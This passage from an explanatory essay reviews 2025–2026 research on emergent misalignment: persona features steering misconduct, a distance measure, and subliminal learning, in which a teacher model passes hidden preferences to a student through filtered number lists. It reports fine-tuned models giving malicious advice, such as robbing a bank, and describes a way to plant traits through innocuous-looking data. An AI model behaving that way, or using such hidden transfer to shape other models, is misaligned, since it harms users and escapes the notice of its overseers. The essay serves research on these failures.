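In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the same effect by training GPT-4o on bad advice in any of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, the model's suggestions for making money quickly included robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning on a reasoning model had a similar effect when the grader rewarded wrong answers. The grader's scores contain far less information than thousands of written answers, so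 the team suspects that training drew on a representation of misconduct that the model already had.

The researchers looked for that representation using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after the harmful training. They then strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o and kept the ten that had the most control over misconduct. Weakening these ten in the badly behaved models reduced the misconduct.

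The feature with the strongest effect responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it "toxic persona". Several others respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of characters, including malicious ones. When the model is later trained on insecure code, strengthening the features of a malicious character makes that code more probable and so lowers the training penalty. But those features also affect what the model writes about other subjects. Some of the reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their chains of thought, which further supports this proposal.

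In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of persona features in four models with public weights. They searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model caused as many as 62% of its answers to be misaligned.

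The toxic persona feature can also give an early warning. Wang and colleagues trained models on good and bad examples mixed in different proportions. The feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the model still scored zero on the misconduct test. Misconduct appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. This early warning is closer to a real prediction than the persona account is, but the researchers could identify the feature only because they had already studied models that misbehaved.

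### Characters or distance

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model takes on a generally evil character. They argue that misconduct spreads from the training data to similar prompts, and that one can measure the similarity before the harmful training starts. Their measure is

$$d(x)=1-\cos\big(h(x),\ \bar h_{\text{train}}\big)$$

Here *h*(*x*) is the original model's activation vector for a prompt *x*, and *h̄*<sub>train</sub> is the average vector for the prompts in the harmful data. The distance *d* is 0 when the two vectors point the same way.

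The researchers tested 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. In 12 combinations of model and training data, the prompts closest to the training data got the most malicious answers. The average correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the malice of the answer was −0.73. When the researchers instead told the original models to act evil, distance made little consistent difference.

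The result is impressive, but it predicts less than the title suggests. The researchers calculated the correlations from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that gave the best result. Both choices tend to strengthen a correlation, although the pattern held across many layers. The measure indicates which prompts will get the worst answers after training has damaged the model, but not whether a new set of training data will damage it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that activations from before training predict a model's later alignment scores on different questions.

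These results also do not entirely refute the persona account. A character that a model acquires in training could appear most strongly on prompts that resemble the training data. The comparison with evil instructions is therefore evidence against a complete change of character, but it does not undermine the experiments in which strengthening persona features caused misconduct.

Another of the team's experiments suggests that "misalignment" may be one name for several different changes inside a model. The team took a model that had learned to give bad medical advice and removed the direction in its activations associated with its misconduct. Its rate of misaligned answers fell from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the corresponding direction from a model trained on insecure code raised that model's rate to 15.3%.

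Domingues and colleagues found a similar variety when they tested eight models and 13 sets of training data for eight kinds of misconduct. Models with similar overall rates of misconduct could differ greatly in what they did wrong. They also describe two other explanations, one based on the intentions that the data imply and one on the training process. Anna Soligo and colleagues, for example, argue that broad misconduct is easier for a model to learn than misconduct limited to one task. Supporters of each explanation have used different models and data, so nobody has yet properly tested them against one another.

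There is good evidence that persona features help cause the misconduct, but researchers agree less about why a particular set of data activates them. The human parallel is only partial. A person can also infer from a few dishonest examples what sort of character an employer wants, but a programmer who spent a month writing insecure code would be unlikely to start recommending electrocution.

### A preference hidden in numbers

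In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pass a preference to another through data that never mention it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the steps of the experiment:

1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
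3. They train a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names cats more than it did before, and one reply began "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

Filtering the answers rules out open references to cats. To check that training on numbers doesn't itself change the student's favourite animal, researchers also train students on lists from a teacher without the preference. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes two further tests by Cloud and colleagues. In one, they shuffled the numbers across all the answers, which destroyed their order and sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano. In the other, they used a teacher and student with independent starting weights, and the preference did not transfer.

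Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why shared starting weights matter. Suppose a teacher and a student begin with identical weights, and a small amount of training shifts the teacher's. If the student then takes a small training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any subject, its weights can't move against the teacher's shift. They will move partly in the same direction if the shift changed those outputs at all.

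A network with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how this works. Its liking for cats equals *a*, and the number it writes equals *a* + *b*. The teacher and student start as identical copies of this network, with both weights at 0. Training the teacher to like cats raises its *a* to 0.1, which also raises its number to 0.1. The student learns only to match that number. Both weights affect the number equally, so training raises each to 0.05. The student's liking for cats is now half the teacher's, although nobody trained it on anything about cats. If the student's liking for cats had depended on a third weight, *c*, instead of *a*, learning to match the number would not have changed it.

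*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem guarantees the direction of only the student's first training step, while real training takes many. The theorem also applies only to teachers whose weights have changed, so it doesn't cover a teacher that was just instructed to love cats. But Cloud and colleagues did get the effect with teachers that had acquired the preference through training, so the theorem is relevant to those experiments.

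### Does the student need the same starting point?

Tang and colleagues tested this condition with small models whose starting weights and training data they could vary. They counted a run as a success if the student favoured the teacher's animal more than any comparison student did. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of runs succeeded, and the typical successful student became 35 percentage points more likely to name the animal. When the models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% succeeded, and the typical increase was 0.8 points.

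A shared start is therefore not necessary, but it made the effect far stronger in these experiments. The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so transfer between different models doesn't contradict it but does need another explanation. In the Pythia models, part of that explanation may be how often each number occurs. When the researchers replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that occurred with the same frequencies, 40 to 92% of the transfer within the same model remained, but only 5 to 36% remained in the OLMo models.

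Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They trained students with LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The effect was weak if the added set was too small or too large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model. Without training, Qwen2.5-7B named wolves in 8.9% of answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it named them in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% without it.

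The dependence on context is well supported, but the title's claim that the effect is an artifact of LoRA now looks too strong, because Tang and colleagues later produced the effect in a small Pythia model while training all its weights.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, come closest to predicting which preferences will pass from teacher to student. They found that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts on the teacher much like a single vector added to its activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. This suggests that researchers can test a preference without a student, by adding the teacher's vector to the original model and checking whether it starts to name the animal. Across 16 animals, the strength of this response correlated at 0.75 with how well the preference later transferred to a Qwen student. Preferences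 for the four animals where the vector had no effect did not transfer.

What the student learns is less clear. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that if the teacher always likes the animal, a student that names it may have acquired the preference or just a tendency to mention it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that related traits can become more likely too. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, students of wolf-loving teachers often named the wolverine.

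Of the cases in this section, subliminal learning has the weakest human parallel. People don't come to love cats by studying lists of numbers written by a cat lover. The theorem suggests a reason, because it requires the student to start as an exact copy of its teacher, and no two people have identical brains. But the strange part is how the student learns, so this case supports the claim that models are alien in origin more than the claim that they reason by alien steps.

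### Which oddities persist, and how common they are

The clearest evidence from a 2026 model comes from Li and colleagues, who found broad misconduct in Qwen3.5-27B after narrow training on insecure code. The 2026 studies of subliminal learning described here used older models, such as Qwen2.5 and Pythia, so they confirm the effect but don't show how strong it is in the newest systems. Glitch tokens can occur in any new model whose developers build the tokenizer from text that they later leave out of training. The evidence above for the 9.11 error dates from 2024, and the reports about the seahorse from 2025.

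People collect and share these cases because they are strange, so the collection can't show how common they are. The *Seahorse Benchmark* (SeahorseBench, 2025), for example, began when a single post on X on 6 September 2025 led its makers to test other models for the same failure. People don't post the millions of emoji requests that models answer correctly. A list of fifty failures would look equally striking whether they came from a thousand conversations or a billion.

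Laboratory results involve selection too. Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning in Qwen2.5-7B for only four animals. Nief and colleagues found it for several more by changing the training settings, but not for dolphins, and they did not find it at all in Llama 3.1. Studies of emergent misalignment have often used no more than about fifty questions, and sometimes fewer than ten. Researchers chose these questions because the answers might reveal misconduct. The 822 prompts Li and colleagues used had passed a similar filter. To estimate how often models behave strangely in ordinary use, researchers would need a random sample of ordinary requests and a definition of "strange" fixed before they read the answers.
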